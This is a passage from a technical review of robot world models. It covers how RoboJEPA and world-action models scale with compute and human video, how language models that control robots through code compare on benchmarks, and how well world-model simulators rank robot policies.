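| RoboJEPA, 22 million | 30% (30%) | 2% (34%) | 17% (30%) |
| 50 million | 30% (30%) | 8% (51%) | 13% (27%) |
| 100 million | 27% (27%) | 20% (72%) | 10% (20%) |
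| 300 million | 37% (37%) | 18% (52%) | 17% (43%) |
| 1 billion | 50% (50%) | 24% (53%) | 10% (38%) |
| 2 billion | 43% (43%) | 40% (60%) | 31% (47%) |
| 4 billion | 60% (60%) | 30% (54%) | 21% (49%) |
| 8 billion | 67% (67%) | 50% (65%) | 27% (42%) |
| π₀-FAST | 22% (35%) | 12% (20%) | 40% (55%) |
| π₀.₅ | 5% (25%) | 0% (12%) | 53% (69%) |

Average success over the three tasks rises from 16% for the smallest RoboJEPA model to 48% for the largest. The paper reports 30 attempts per task for each RoboJEPA model, but lifting rates such as 2% and 8% are impossible with 30 attempts and fit 50. With so few attempts, neighbouring sizes are hard to tell apart. For example, a grasping rate of 67% means 20 successes out of 30, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%. The largest model is clearly better than the smallest at grasping and lifting. At pick and place, the smallest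 succeeded about 5 times and the largest about 8, a difference that could easily be chance. The 2-billion-parameter model did best on that task.

Pick-and-place success rose from 21% to 27% between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while average progress fell from 49% to 42%. The larger model got less far in the attempts it failed, averaging about 21% progress compared with 35% for the smaller model. Success differed by only about two attempts, so neither change deserves much weight.

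The lifting task shows more clearly what improved with scale. The 100-million-parameter model made the most progress of any model, at 72%, but succeeded in only 20% of attempts. Small models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, whereas models with 2 billion parameters or more kept the gripper closed. Zholus and colleagues also saw larger models recover after approaching an object badly, while smaller ones moved smoothly but tended to depend on a single grasp attempt.

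The last two rows of the table show vision-language-action models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into actions. They are poor baselines for judging planning because they differ from RoboJEPA in other ways too. Their developers had tuned them on DROID, while RoboJEPA trained on a mixture of data that includes it. The policies controlled the speed of the arm's joints 15 times a second, while RoboJEPA waited for each movement to finish. RoboJEPA also received a photograph of the finished task instead of an instruction. The policies' trouble with lifting may be partly about language, since a policy that places objects correctly in 53% of attempts can evidently pick them up, and Zholus and colleagues suspect that DROID contains few instructions with the word "lift".

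Some of RoboJEPA's failures may be due to the search rather than the world model, because its planner has not learned which actions are worth trying. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a world-action model that predicts features and also proposes the actions that the planner evaluates. Success on tasks involving contact rose from 28.6% with earlier feature-predicting models to 89.7%, and success on long tasks rose from 10.9% to 46.2%. Planning was also 32 times faster. LeWAM trains its encoder together with everything else, so better proposals may not account for the whole gain. Still, a weak result in a planning test does not by itself show that the world model needs more compute.

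### The encoder that did not scale

Zholus and colleagues started with an older encoder, V-JEPA 2, but could not get the predictor to scale. The predictor often collapsed beyond a certain size, and adding data tended to make training unstable.

V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 are almost equally good at recognising what an image or video shows, with published accuracies of 85.1% and 85.5% on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. V-JEPA 2 scores higher on a test of intuitive physics, at 66.0% against 58.8%. V-JEPA 2.1 is far better at describing where things are. It roughly doubles the score for outlining objects, from 24.4 to 47.9, and halves the error in estimating depth.

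This result leads Zholus and colleagues to suggest that precise local features matter more for scaling a robot world model than features linked to physical understanding. That is plausible for a planner that compares images patch by patch, but the comparison can't confirm it because the newer encoder also has twice as many parameters and a different training recipe. The comparison does show that a failure to scale may come from the prediction target, so a team should try another encoder before concluding that its data or the size of its predictor is the problem.

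### When more data did not improve planning

The models that Garrido and colleagues trained on internet video take latent actions, so the planner needs a small network to translate robot commands into them. On DROID recordings, the planner searched for three actions that would bring the arm to the position in a later frame. The researchers compared the planned movement with the recorded one:

Δ = ‖Σ a_planned − Σ a_recorded‖₁

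The best version missed by 0.10 metres. V-JEPA 2-AC, an earlier model trained on robot commands, missed by 0.15 metres, and the best model trained on robot commands missed by 0.05 metres.

Garrido and colleagues then varied model size, training time and the amount of video. Prediction improved with all three. Planning improved clearly with longer training, but larger models helped mainly when the latent actions contained added noise, and more video produced no significant trend.

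| | RoboJEPA | Latent-action study |
|---|---|---|
| Training footage | Robot recordings with commands | Internet video without commands |
| Encoder | V-JEPA 2.1 | V-JEPA 2 |
| What the researchers varied | Model size and training time | Model size, training time and amount of data |
| Actions in the prediction test | Recorded commands | Latent actions inferred from the real next frame |
| Planning test | Closed loop, in simulation and on a real arm | Planned movement compared with a recording |

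The two studies agree on training time. RoboJEPA's measure of compute combines model size and training time on a fixed dataset, so its results can't contradict a finding about the amount of data.

The lack of a data trend may also be because most of the extra footage never reaches the model. A standard run in the latent-action study processes about 31 million four-second clips, which cover only 1% of the frames in the full dataset. Garrido and colleagues saw results get worse only when they cut the dataset to about that 1%. A longer run might have made better use of the rest.

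The way prediction was tested may also explain why better prediction did not lead to better planning. The model received latent actions computed from the frame it had to predict, so part of any improvement in prediction could come from latent actions that describe that frame more fully. A planner can't use this extra information because it has only the robot's commands. This fits the paper's finding that the loosest bottlenecks did not give the best rollouts from robot commands.

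The planning task, moving an arm to a nearby position, was also easy. RoboJEPA acquired this skill first, at about 10²⁰ operations, and improved little at it afterwards. Garrido and colleagues suggest that simple tasks may hide the benefits of scale. Their test had 64 episodes from 16 videos, so it could also have missed a modest effect.

The kind of footage affected the planning error. With one type of latent action, replacing half of the internet video with DROID recordings cut the error from 0.14 to 0.09 metres, and training on DROID alone cut it to 0.08. The best result with DROID data in the mix was 0.06 metres, close to the 0.05 of the model trained on real commands. The test also used DROID recordings, which favours training on them, but a team building a controller for a particular robot can similarly match its training data to that robot.

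## Testing transfer by training a robot policy from the model

Many groups that work with large video models train the network further on demonstrations so that it outputs actions directly, without the kind of search RoboJEPA uses. The first phase of training needs no robot, so the policy can benefit from far more footage. But the policy's success also depends on the demonstrations, so a good score doesn't show that the video training helped.

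Studies of this approach measure three things: how good the predicted video is, how far the predicted actions are from a demonstrator's, and how often the robot completes its task. Only the task completion rate tests control, and few studies measure it together with either of the others.

### Two routes from video to action

One route keeps the video predictor and the action model apart. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, write it as

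ôₜ₊₁ = W(oₜ, ℓ)
âₜ = D(oₜ, ôₜ₊₁)

W is a video predictor that receives the current frame and a written instruction ℓ, and D is an inverse dynamics model. If the instruction is to put a cup on a shelf, W generates a frame with the gripper closer to the cup, and D infers the movement that would produce that frame. W receives no action, so it has to predict both what a competent robot would do and the result. A team can train D separately, on recordings of any task, and replace W without changing D.

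The other route is a world-action model, in which one network produces both the video and the actions. Designs differ in how much of the predicted future the action part can use. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs built on Wan 2.2, a video generator with 5 billion parameters. In the fastest, the action part receives only the current frame, and the network generates no video when it controls the robot. In a video-first design, the network generates the future frames first. It then produces actions that fit them, much as a separate inverse dynamics model would.

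The tests used RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. Each policy learned from 50 demonstrations per task, all recorded in plain scenes. The group tested each policy in the same plain scenes, in scenes with new backgrounds and table textures, and under full randomisation, which also changes the lighting, clutter and table height.

The most informative comparison uses a network trained to choose actions with or without generating video first. With the same weights, generating the video first raised success from 73.4% to 82.0% in plain scenes and from 48.4% to 57.0% with new backgrounds. The predicted frames therefore helped the robot directly, in addition to anything the network learned by training on video. This qualifies the finding that Fast-WAM performs competitively without generating frames. But generating them first doubles the number of sampling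 steps that the network must run one after another.

### Plausible video that a robot can't follow

Keeping the two parts separate lets researchers find out which one fails. Zhao and colleagues trained an inverse dynamics model called AoE on 9,637 hours of robot recordings. It describes the gripper's movement by its position in the camera image and its change in depth, and standard geometry converts this into commands for a particular robot. They tested it on tasks absent from the training data, keeping AoE fixed and changing only the source of the future frames. The table gives success rates on RoboTwin and on LIBERO, another simulated benchmark.

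| Source of the actions | LIBERO | RoboTwin, easy | RoboTwin, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions, replayed | 72.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| AoE with recorded video | 57.0% | 65.3% | 60.7% |
| AoE with video from Cosmos | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| AoE with video from Wan 2.2 | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| AoE with Cosmos video, after training with an action-based loss | 51.7% | 57.7% | 36.4% |
| AoE with Wan 2.2 video, after the same training | 47.0% | 59.6% | 40.4% |

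Recorded video contains most of the information a robot needs, but almost none of it appeared in video from the two generators. Even with 50 attempts per task, Cosmos reached only 5.9% on LIBERO. Zhao and colleagues inspected the failures and found that the generators used their capacity on the background. The gripper looked flat, and its fingers took physically impossible positions.

Their remedy is an extra training loss, which they call VITA. It passes each generated frame ô′ through the frozen AoE and compares the result with two targets:

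L = ‖f(o, ô′) − f(o, o′)‖² + ‖f(o, ô′) − v‖²

Here f is AoE's output, o′ is the recorded future frame and v is the target computed from the recorded action. The loss heavily penalizes a misplaced finger, but it doesn't penalize an error in the wallpaper unless that error changes the inferred action. With this loss, the success rate on LIBERO rose from almost zero to about 50%.

AoE provides both the training signal and the test in this experiment, which could inflate the result. World-action models that choose their own actions give more independent evidence. Adding the loss to the training of one such model, LingBot-VA, raised its success rate from 35.1% to 47.2% on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the benchmark with altered scenes. The gain depended on a well-trained AoE. With versions of AoE trained on 3,500 hours or less, LingBot-VA did worse than it did without the added loss.

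### When better video prediction matters

These experiments compare generated video with recorded video, but a team choosing a compute budget needs to know whether a policy improves as the generated video gets gradually better. The robotics company Rhoda AI tested this most directly in a September 2026 post, *Does Scaling Web-Video Pre-training Help Real Robots Do Real Work?* Rhoda compared seven checkpoints by prediction quality on held-out web video and by success on one industrial task.

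The success rates for three compute budgets were within 8 percentage points of one another with all the available demonstrations, but 31 points apart with a quarter of them. One would expect this if video training and demonstrations teach some of the same things, so that either can make up for a shortage of the other. But the evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 14 experiments (p = 0.07), and we can't tell from a single task how general the pattern is.

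Ma and colleagues found something similar in simulation, where they could run many more attempts. With 10 demonstrations per task, 5,000 hours of human video raised success in plain scenes from 34.5% to 50.1%. With 50 demonstrations, even 10,000 hours raised it only from 69.5% to 80.0%.

Extra demonstrations were a poor substitute for more video when the scene changed. Under full randomisation, a policy with 5,000 hours of video and 25 demonstrations per task succeeded in 21.8% of attempts, compared with 16.2% for one with 500 hours and 50 demonstrations. All the demonstrations came from plain scenes, so more of them couldn't teach the policy about clutter or unfamiliar lighting. A robot that moves between kitchens therefore has more to gain from a larger video model than a factory robot that always works at the same bench, which may gain little once it has enough demonstrations.

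### Small falls in error, large gains in success

The largest reported experiment with human video is DYNA-2, a world-action model that Dyna Robotics announced in August 2026. The company says it trained the model on over a million hours of first-person footage. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, by topicqueue, reports that the company also trained versions on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours. After further training on robot data, the four versions, from least to most video, scored 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% on 14 tasks.

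The model's prediction error changed far less. Its reported scaling exponent is −0.0184, so a thousandfold increase in video multiplies the error by

1,000^(−0.0184) ≈ 0.88

which is a fall of 12%.

If a task consists of many steps, each with the same small chance of failure, raising success from 20% to 53% requires the failure rate per step to fall by about 60%. If it had fallen by only 12%, as the average error did, success would have risen to just 24%. The average error therefore does not reflect most of the improvement. Much of that error may be irreducible, in which case the reducible part could have fallen by far more than 12%.

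Success at turning a key in a lockbox may explain much of the last increase. It stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% at a million. If this is one of the 14 tasks and the overall score is a simple average, it accounts for more than 6 of the 8 points gained between the two largest versions. Dyna hasn't announced a public release of the model, so other groups can't rerun the tests.

A smaller study gives both the action errors and some results on a robot. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, trained a world-action model on 100 to 5,000 hours of first-person video, using estimated hand movements as action labels. They then trained every version on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations and measured its action error on recordings it had not seen. The error followed

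L = a − b ln D

where D is the number of hours of human video. On tasks absent from the demonstrations, it fell from 0.0234 to 0.0204, or 13%, and the line fitted well (R² = 0.94). On familiar tasks it fell by 16%, from 0.0080 to 0.0067, with a looser fit (R² = 0.86). Training on robot recordings in place of human video worked nearly as well for familiar tasks, but the error on unfamiliar ones stayed near 0.025 however many hours the group used.

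On a real two-armed robot, the version trained on human video succeeded in 92.5% of attempts with familiar objects and 90.0% with new ones. The same network without that training succeeded in 40.0% and 0%. The robot tests didn't include the version trained on robot recordings, so they don't show that human video beats robot data on hardware, although the abstract of *HumanScale* could give that impression. They also covered only two versions of the model, too few to relate success to action error.

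AoE's own training shows a clearer trend. As Zhao and colleagues increased its data from 500 to 9,500 hours, the average error in the gripper's position in the image fell from 12.6 to 3.6 pixels, and success with recorded video rose from 1.7% to 57.0%. Success could have risen so much because a grasp works only when the error is below some threshold. For example, a gripper may be able to close around a cup's handle when it is 4 pixels off but not when it is 12 pixels off.

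| Experiment | What changed | Fall in error | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-2 | 1,000 to 1 million hours of human video | 12% in prediction error | 20% to 53% |
| *HumanScale* | No human video to 5,000 hours | 24% in action error on unfamiliar tasks | 0% to 90% with new objects |
| AoE | 500 to 9,500 hours of robot data | 71% in gripper position | 1.7% to 57.0% |

The table gives no general rate for converting lower error into higher success. DYNA-2's success rose by 33 points with a 12% fall in error, while AoE's rose by 55 points with a far larger fall. The three errors are different quantities, and the tasks differ in how much precision they require. A team can use an error curve to see whether training is still making progress, but it needs its own robot trials to learn how much a further 5% fall in error would raise success.

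### More hours and more variety

Ma and colleagues measured success directly in the Open-HumanWAM project. They assembled 50,000 hours of first-person video with estimated hand movements, about four fifths of it from HumanNet, and trained world-action models on subsets of different sizes. For the design whose action part sees only the current frame, success after training on robot demonstrations followed

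success = a + b log₁₀ H

where H is the number of hours of human video. Between 100 and 10,000 hours, each tenfold increase added 4.4 points in plain scenes, 15.9 with new backgrounds and 10.2 under full randomisation.

The video-first design began from a higher level and extended the series to 50,000 hours.

| Hours of human video | Plain scenes | New backgrounds | Full randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
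| None | 87.9% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 87–89% | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 87–89% | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 | 87–89% | 73.2% | 42.9% |

Here human video made almost no difference in plain scenes, where the demonstrations were already enough. Testing only under the conditions of the demonstrations would have made the extra 50,000 hours look useless.

A straight line in log hours can't continue indefinitely, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. At the average rate between 100 and 50,000 hours, the score with new backgrounds would reach that limit at about 50 million hours, so the curve must flatten before then. The series also mixes the effect of data with that of compute. The group used larger batches for larger datasets because models trained on small datasets stopped improving early and sometimes got worse. As a result, the 50,000-hour model processed 16 times as many clips in each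 training step as the 100-hour one. A team that adds footage without adding compute may not get the same gain.

The group also tested several checkpoints from each run and reported the best score for each kind of scene separately. Picking the best of several noisy scores slightly inflates all the reported scores, and a team with a real robot can rarely test that many checkpoints.

To separate the effects of variety and volume, Ma and colleagues built two series of datasets, both ending in the same 5,000-hour collection of 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes. In the first series, the smaller datasets covered all the tasks and scenes but had fewer recordings of each. In the second, the smaller datasets also covered fewer tasks and scenes, down to 62 tasks and 222 scenes at 100 hours. With new backgrounds, each tenfold increase in hours raised success by 4.7 points more in the second series than in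 the first.

The group concludes that data should grow in variety as well as in hours. But both series end with the same data, so the steeper line is steeper mainly because it starts lower. If the two fitted lines meet at 5,000 hours, the narrow 100-hour dataset was about 8 points behind the broad one. The result is therefore most useful to groups with small budgets, which should film many tasks in many places before repeating any of them.

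*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports a similar result for robot recordings. Its world-action model, DreamZero, succeeded in 50% of attempts after training on 500 hours of varied robot data, and in 33% after training on 500 hours of repetitive data covering 70 tasks. The paper suggests that earlier training gives the network most of its ability to predict video, but that the network must still learn which actions produce which changes, which requires seeing actions in many different situations.

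Variety may also explain why human video did better than robot recordings when Ma and colleagues compared equal amounts of each. At 100 hours, robot data had a small advantage in the altered scenes. From 500 hours onwards, human video was ahead in all three settings. With new backgrounds, 5,000 hours of human video gave a score of 52.3%, compared with 45.6% for the same amount of robot data. The score with only 1,000 hours of human video was 48.2%.

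Most first-person video comes from a single head camera, but many robots also have wrist cameras. Adding the wrist views only when training on robot demonstrations lowered the current-frame design's success rate with new backgrounds from 46% to about 34%. The success rate fell much less in the video-first design, and further training on human video with wrist cameras reversed most of the drop.

### How much of the gain comes from predicting video

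In each of these experiments, either the network trained on hand movements as well as video, or the published results don't separate the effects of the two. Dyna Robotics presents DYNA-2 as a way to train on video alone, without action data, which is scarce. Ma and colleagues tested how well training on video alone works, and their result is discouraging.

One experiment compared two models trained on the same 1,000 hours of human video. One predicted only the video, while the other also predicted hand movements for about half of the footage. After both had trained on the same robot demonstrations, the video-only model succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with new backgrounds and the model that also predicted hand movements succeeded in 34.8%. Extending the training on human video from 10,000 to 30,000 steps left the video-only model's success rate near 13%, but raised that of a model that also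 predicted hand movements from 30.0% to 40.4%.

This experiment used the current-frame design, in which the action part can't use the predicted frames. Training on video alone could still help in a video-first design, which has more ways to benefit from the predictions. But the result shows that a network can train on video prediction for thousands of steps without improving the policy later trained from it.

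Another of the group's experiments changed success rates without noticeably changing video loss. The human video datasets describe hand positions differently. For example, the vertical axis points up in one and down in another. The group trained one model on the original descriptions and another on the same clips with the descriptions converted to a common system. Video losses were similar, but the conversion raised success from 43.2% to 52.2% with new backgrounds and from 18.0% to 26.4% under full randomisation. A team comparing only video loss would have had no reason to choose the better model. Action loss was lower with the converted labels, but the two action losses have different targets and aren't strictly comparable.

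Similarly, lower training loss in an inverse dynamics model doesn't guarantee better control. Zhao and colleagues compared AoE with a version that predicts positions in the robot's own coordinates. That version had a lower training loss (0.026 against 0.047) but never succeeded on unfamiliar tasks, while AoE had a 29.2% success rate. It had learned the coordinate system of its training environments, which didn't apply elsewhere.

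*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* reports better results with a larger video generator. The 14-billion-parameter version of DreamZero succeeded in 50% of attempts, compared with 21% for the 5-billion-parameter version. The smaller model more often generated false details, and its actions followed them. In the same study, enlarging vision-language-action models didn't solve their difficulty with varied data. Two sizes can't establish a scaling law, and the comparison can't separate the effect of size from any other differences between the two video generators.

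A model can also predict motion without generating images. In *μ0*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast the three-dimensional paths of selected points on objects, tools and hands. They then froze it and trained a separate action network that takes its internal features as input. Enlarging the forecasting model from 342 million to 2.59 billion parameters cut its error over the longest horizon by 7%, and training it on twenty times as much data cut the error by 5%.

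The forecaster's features improved control much less when the action network was larger. In a simulated kitchen, adding them to an action network of 200 million parameters raised success from 10.6% to 25.6%. With 400 million parameters, success rose only from 28.3% to 30.3%, a difference of eight attempts in 400 that could easily be chance. Doubling the size of the action network without the forecaster helped slightly more than adding the forecaster to the small one. A gain measured with a small policy may therefore disappear with a larger one.

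On a real robot arm, however, the forecaster still helped the policy with the larger action network, which succeeded in 91.7% of attempts over three tasks, 18 points more than without the forecaster. Lee and colleagues didn't train policies on forecasters of different sizes, so their scaling results concern prediction only. They also added random errors to the predicted paths, which lowered success in the kitchen from 30.3% to 27.5%. This fits the idea that accurate forecasts help, but suggests a 5% improvement in the forecasts would have very little effect on this policy.

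### Adding human video to robot data

In the Open-HumanWAM experiments so far, every policy trained on demonstrations of the tasks it had to perform. To test a robot without this training, Ma and colleagues built HumanWAM-Goal, a 16-billion-parameter world-action model that starts from NVIDIA's Cosmos 3. It learns from human and robot data together and receives a picture of the finished task.

The group kept 14,618 hours of robot data fixed and varied the amount of human video. Each version then attempted 20 tasks, ten times each, on a real two-armed wheeled robot, without demonstrations of those tasks.

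| Human video added | All tasks | 10 easy tasks | 10 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 32% | 8% |
| 15,901 hours | 26.0% | 34% | 18% |
| 45,938 hours | 30.5% | 42% | 19% |
| 45,938 hours, with half of each batch from robots | 29.0% | 31% | 27% |

With the most human video, twelve tasks improved, seven stayed the same and one got worse: success at lifting a block fell from 80% to 30%. With only ten attempts per task, no single comparison is conclusive, but gains on twelve tasks are unlikely to be due to chance.

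The experiment in the last row tests whether so much human video had diluted the effect of the robot data. The group stresses that using equal shares of the two raised success on hard tasks from 19% to 27%. But success on easy tasks fell by 11 points, so the overall score was no better. The right mixture seems to depend on the task, and this experiment gives no general rule for choosing it.

In simulation, the group also varied the robot data. Increasing it from 2,005 to 14,618 hours raised success without demonstrations from 2.8% to 11.5%, and then adding 45,938 hours of human video raised it to 13.9%. Per hour, the added robot data contributed about 13 times as much as the human video. This is partly because later data usually adds less, whatever its source. It is also because a robot that gets no demonstrations has to learn its controls from the main training data, and human video can't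 teach them.

The order reversed once the policies received demonstrations. Under randomised conditions, success had levelled off at about 71% between 8,475 and 14,618 hours of robot data, and the human video raised it to 74.4%. Robot data therefore seems more useful for a policy that must work immediately, and human video for one that a team will adapt to its own tasks.

### Language models that control robots by writing code

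World-action models did well in 2026 comparisons of dedicated robot policies. In June, NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and DreamZero ranked second and third on the RoboArena leaderboard, behind Spirit AI's Spirit v1.6, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. In the RoboTwin results that Ma and colleagues collected, HumanWAM-Goal averaged 88.7%, compared with 77.1% for the best vision-language-action model.

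By November, general language models had overtaken every system designed specifically for robots in one broad ranking. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks into a single rating, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 second. Both control a robot by writing code. They had raised the top rating by 281 points in eight days, while dedicated robot models kept improving at their earlier, slower pace. MWA-Phoenix, a world-action model, had been among the leaders shortly before.

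Some benchmark tasks favour language models for reasons unrelated to predicting motion. RoboDojo, for example, has tasks that require a robot to remember earlier observations or to add and subtract. HumanWAM-Vanilla, the version of Open-HumanWAM trained on human video before its robot demonstrations, has no separate memory or reasoning module. It succeeded in 33.0% of attempts at tasks that require long sequences of actions, but only 6.0% of attempts at tasks that test memory.

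But reasoning doesn't explain the whole lead. Playground found the top system's odds on precision tasks rose 21-fold in three months, after a year without measurable progress. GPT-6.2 Astra also rated 382 points higher than its coding ability predicted. Playground believes AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, though public results can't confirm it.

The ranking shows that a system doesn't have to generate future video to lead these benchmarks. It can't show whether a world-action model improves as its video prediction gets better, because the systems differ in almost everything else. The two approaches could also be combined. Language models can work at several levels of control, and *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested them with interfaces from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. Ma and colleagues designed HumanWAM-Goal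 so that a language model acting as a planner could give it a picture of the next goal and leave the movements to the policy.

Speed and cost are reasons to divide the work this way. On the hardest tasks of RoboDojo's real-robot version, the best language model finished one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task, including failed attempts. A single attempt therefore takes roughly three minutes and costs about $12. The policy built on μ0 produces its next group of actions in a fifth of a second, which lets it respond while a cup is still sliding.

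## Using the model as a simulator for policies

Testing policies on hardware is slow. The humanoid robot maker 1X reports in *1X World Model* that a full evaluation in varied homes takes days to weeks. A single checkpoint needs hundreds to thousands of attempts for a reliable score, and one training run can produce dozens of checkpoints. A world model that responds correctly to a policy's actions could replace some of this testing, and could also be used to train the policy.

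### A trial inside the model

Suppose the task is to put a cup on a shelf. A simulated trial goes as follows.

1. The tester gives the world model a real camera frame of the starting scene.
2. The policy receives the frame and the instruction, and outputs a short sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the frames that would follow those actions.
4. The policy receives the predicted frames as if they came from the camera, and chooses its next actions.
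5. After enough rounds, a judge decides whether the cup is on the shelf.

The judge may be a person or, as in *WorldGym*, a vision-language model. 1X trained its world model to output a success score along with the video. Many policies also need to know the positions of the robot's joints, so the model in *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) predicts those as well as several camera views. Its trials took about 25 rounds on simple tasks and often more than 80 on harder ones, so errors had many rounds to build up.

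A policy under test can run into the model's errors even though it doesn't search for them as a planner does, because it makes mistakes that are rare in demonstrations. A model trained only on demonstrations may therefore show a cup rising even when the policy closes the gripper a centimetre short of it. This false success raises the policy's score and hides a fault that the test should have found.

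### Collecting failures

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a robot act and make mistakes without supervision for up to eight hours. A vision-language model proposed tasks from images of the table, and a general robot policy attempted them. Small changes in the wording of the instructions made the policy behave differently. The researchers then compared world models on more than 500 clips from over 20 policies, sorted by what happened in each clip.

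Models trained on six hours of this play and on six hours of human demonstrations had almost the same prediction error on successful attempts, with LPIPS of 0.082 and 0.084. On missed grasps, the kind of data mattered much more than the amount. The error was 0.080 with demonstrations and 0.066 with play, and increasing the play data to 30 hours lowered it only to 0.064. The same increase lowered the error on successful attempts to 0.071.

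1X also found that recordings of its policies' own attempts, especially the failures, were more useful than other kinds of data. Without failures in the training data, its model moved objects into easier positions or misjudged how close the gripper had to be. Failures that operators staged didn't help much, because they differed in obvious ways from the mistakes policies make.

Artificial failures can still be useful if physics determines the result. Wang and colleagues replayed successful grasps in a conventional simulator with the gripper shifted slightly, and kept the attempts in which the object barely rose. These failures made up a tenth of the data for the last stage of adapting their model to a real robot.

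In its data-scaling test, 1X measured how often its model correctly predicted whether a held-out attempt had succeeded, with chance at 50%. On two tasks, accuracy rose as the company increased the training data from 10% to 100% of what it had. On a third, moving objects between shelves, the model reached 63.1% when trained on a small dataset. Adding a dataset almost seven times larger from a different task raised accuracy to 71.2%, so the model had learned something about grasping that carried over between tasks.

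### Do simulated rankings match real ones?

Measuring how far each checkpoint's actions are from an expert's takes fewer resources, but 1X calls this action error an unreliable proxy for real performance. 1X publishes no measurements to support this, but the study of a low-cost robot arm described earlier found the same thing among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations.

1X instead scored checkpoints in its world model and tested many of them on a robot, without telling the operators which one was running. When one checkpoint scored much higher than another in the model, it usually did better on the robot too, though the margins differed. Using a larger image encoder and giving the policy the robot's joint positions also improved results in both the model and the robot tests. The company describes the correlation as high but gives no coefficient or total number of trials.

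The number of policies tested varies between studies. Yin and colleagues tested 18, trained on demonstrations of varying quantity and quality. Runway, a video-generation company, simulated eight policies from the RoboArena benchmark and collected over 16,000 human ratings of how far each simulated attempt got. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Runway's model identified the best and worst policies and made small errors in ranking the six between them. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* also compares eight policies with RoboArena results, using a vision-language model with a written scoring guide as the judge. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests two policies on each of three tasks.

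| Study | Points compared | Simulated trials | Real trials | Correlation | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 18 policies | 900 | 360 | 0.88 | 0.69 to 0.95 |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 policies | 1,450 | RoboArena records | 0.95 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation* | 8 policies | 4,188 | RoboArena leaderboard | 0.989 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Wang and colleagues | 12 policy–task pairs | Started from the real trials | 200 | 0.95 | 0.83 to 0.99 |
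| Zhou and colleagues | 6 policy–task pairs | 720 | 720 | 0.97 | 0.75 to 1.00 |

The ranges come from Fisher's standard formula, which uses the number of points and treats them as independent. They overlap so much that Runway's 0.95 is no evidence of a better simulator than PlayWorld's 0.88. The two studies also tested different policies, and a high correlation across good and bad policies is only weak evidence that a simulator can identify the better of two good ones. With 20 real trials per policy, as in PlayWorld, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even a perfect simulator would show a correlation below 1.

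### Right order, wrong success rates

Chen and colleagues say plainly that they tested the ranking of policies and not their absolute success rates. The two can come apart completely. Let p be a policy's real success rate. Let s be the share of its real successes that the simulated test also counts as successes, and f the share of its real failures that the test counts as successes. The simulated success rate is then

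q = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

If s and f are the same for every policy, the points lie exactly on a straight line, so the correlation is 1 no matter how wrong the rates are.

For example, the best-fitting line through Wang and colleagues' 12 points was q = 0.76p + 18.4, in percentage points, before they added failures to the training data, and q = 0.82p + 10.5 afterwards. By the formula, the share of failures that passed as successes fell from about 18% to 11%. A policy that actually succeeds in 10% of attempts would have scored 26% with the first model and 19% with the second. Despite this improvement, the correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95.

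The same formula explains how a model that is often wrong about single attempts can still rank policies. 1X states that with 70% accuracy, its model picks the better of two checkpoints 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 points. If the mistakes are random and equally common in both directions, s is 0.7 and f is 0.3, and the 15-point gap shrinks to 6 points. Reaching 90% confidence would then take about 230 simulated attempts per checkpoint, compared with about 37 real ones. The extra attempts are worthwhile if they are easy to run in simulation.

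But f is unlikely to be the same for every policy. Suppose two policies each succeed half the time. When the first fails, it misses the cup by a hand's width, and the model predicts every miss correctly. The second misses by millimetres, and the model turns 40% of its misses into successes. Their simulated scores would be 50% and 70%, and running more trials would not correct the second score. A team can check for this by running a few policies on hardware and comparing their values of f before relying on the simulator for the rest.

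### Teaching the model what a small change does

Imagined successes arise because the model has learned to ignore small differences in the action that lead to large differences in the result. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) proposes a training loss, Action Effect Matching, to address this. A robot plays freely while software adds small random nudges to its actions and records the nudges. Suppose that in these recordings, each extra centimetre of push to the right leaves a cup 0.8 centimetres further right on average. The loss penalises the model if the cup in its videos moves only 0.3 centimetres further, or no further at all.

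In symbols, let gᵢ be a feature of the nudge, such as its total size to the right, minus its expected value. Let φⱼ be a feature of the video. The added loss is

L = Σᵢⱼ ( E[gᵢ (φⱼ(O) − φⱼ(Ô))] / sᵢⱼ )²

where O is the recorded video, Ô the generated one, and sᵢⱼ puts the terms on a common scale. If a video feature changes in proportion to the nudge, by β in reality and β̂ in the model, its term is proportional to (β − β̂)². Errors that have nothing to do with the nudge, such as a slightly dark background, cancel out. The average runs over many different scenes, so nobody has to return the cup to the same spot and try several pushes.

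The experiments added this loss to DreamDojo and to NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, then compared success rates in the world model with real success rates. For the UR5e arm, they used success rates from a physics simulator in place of real ones.

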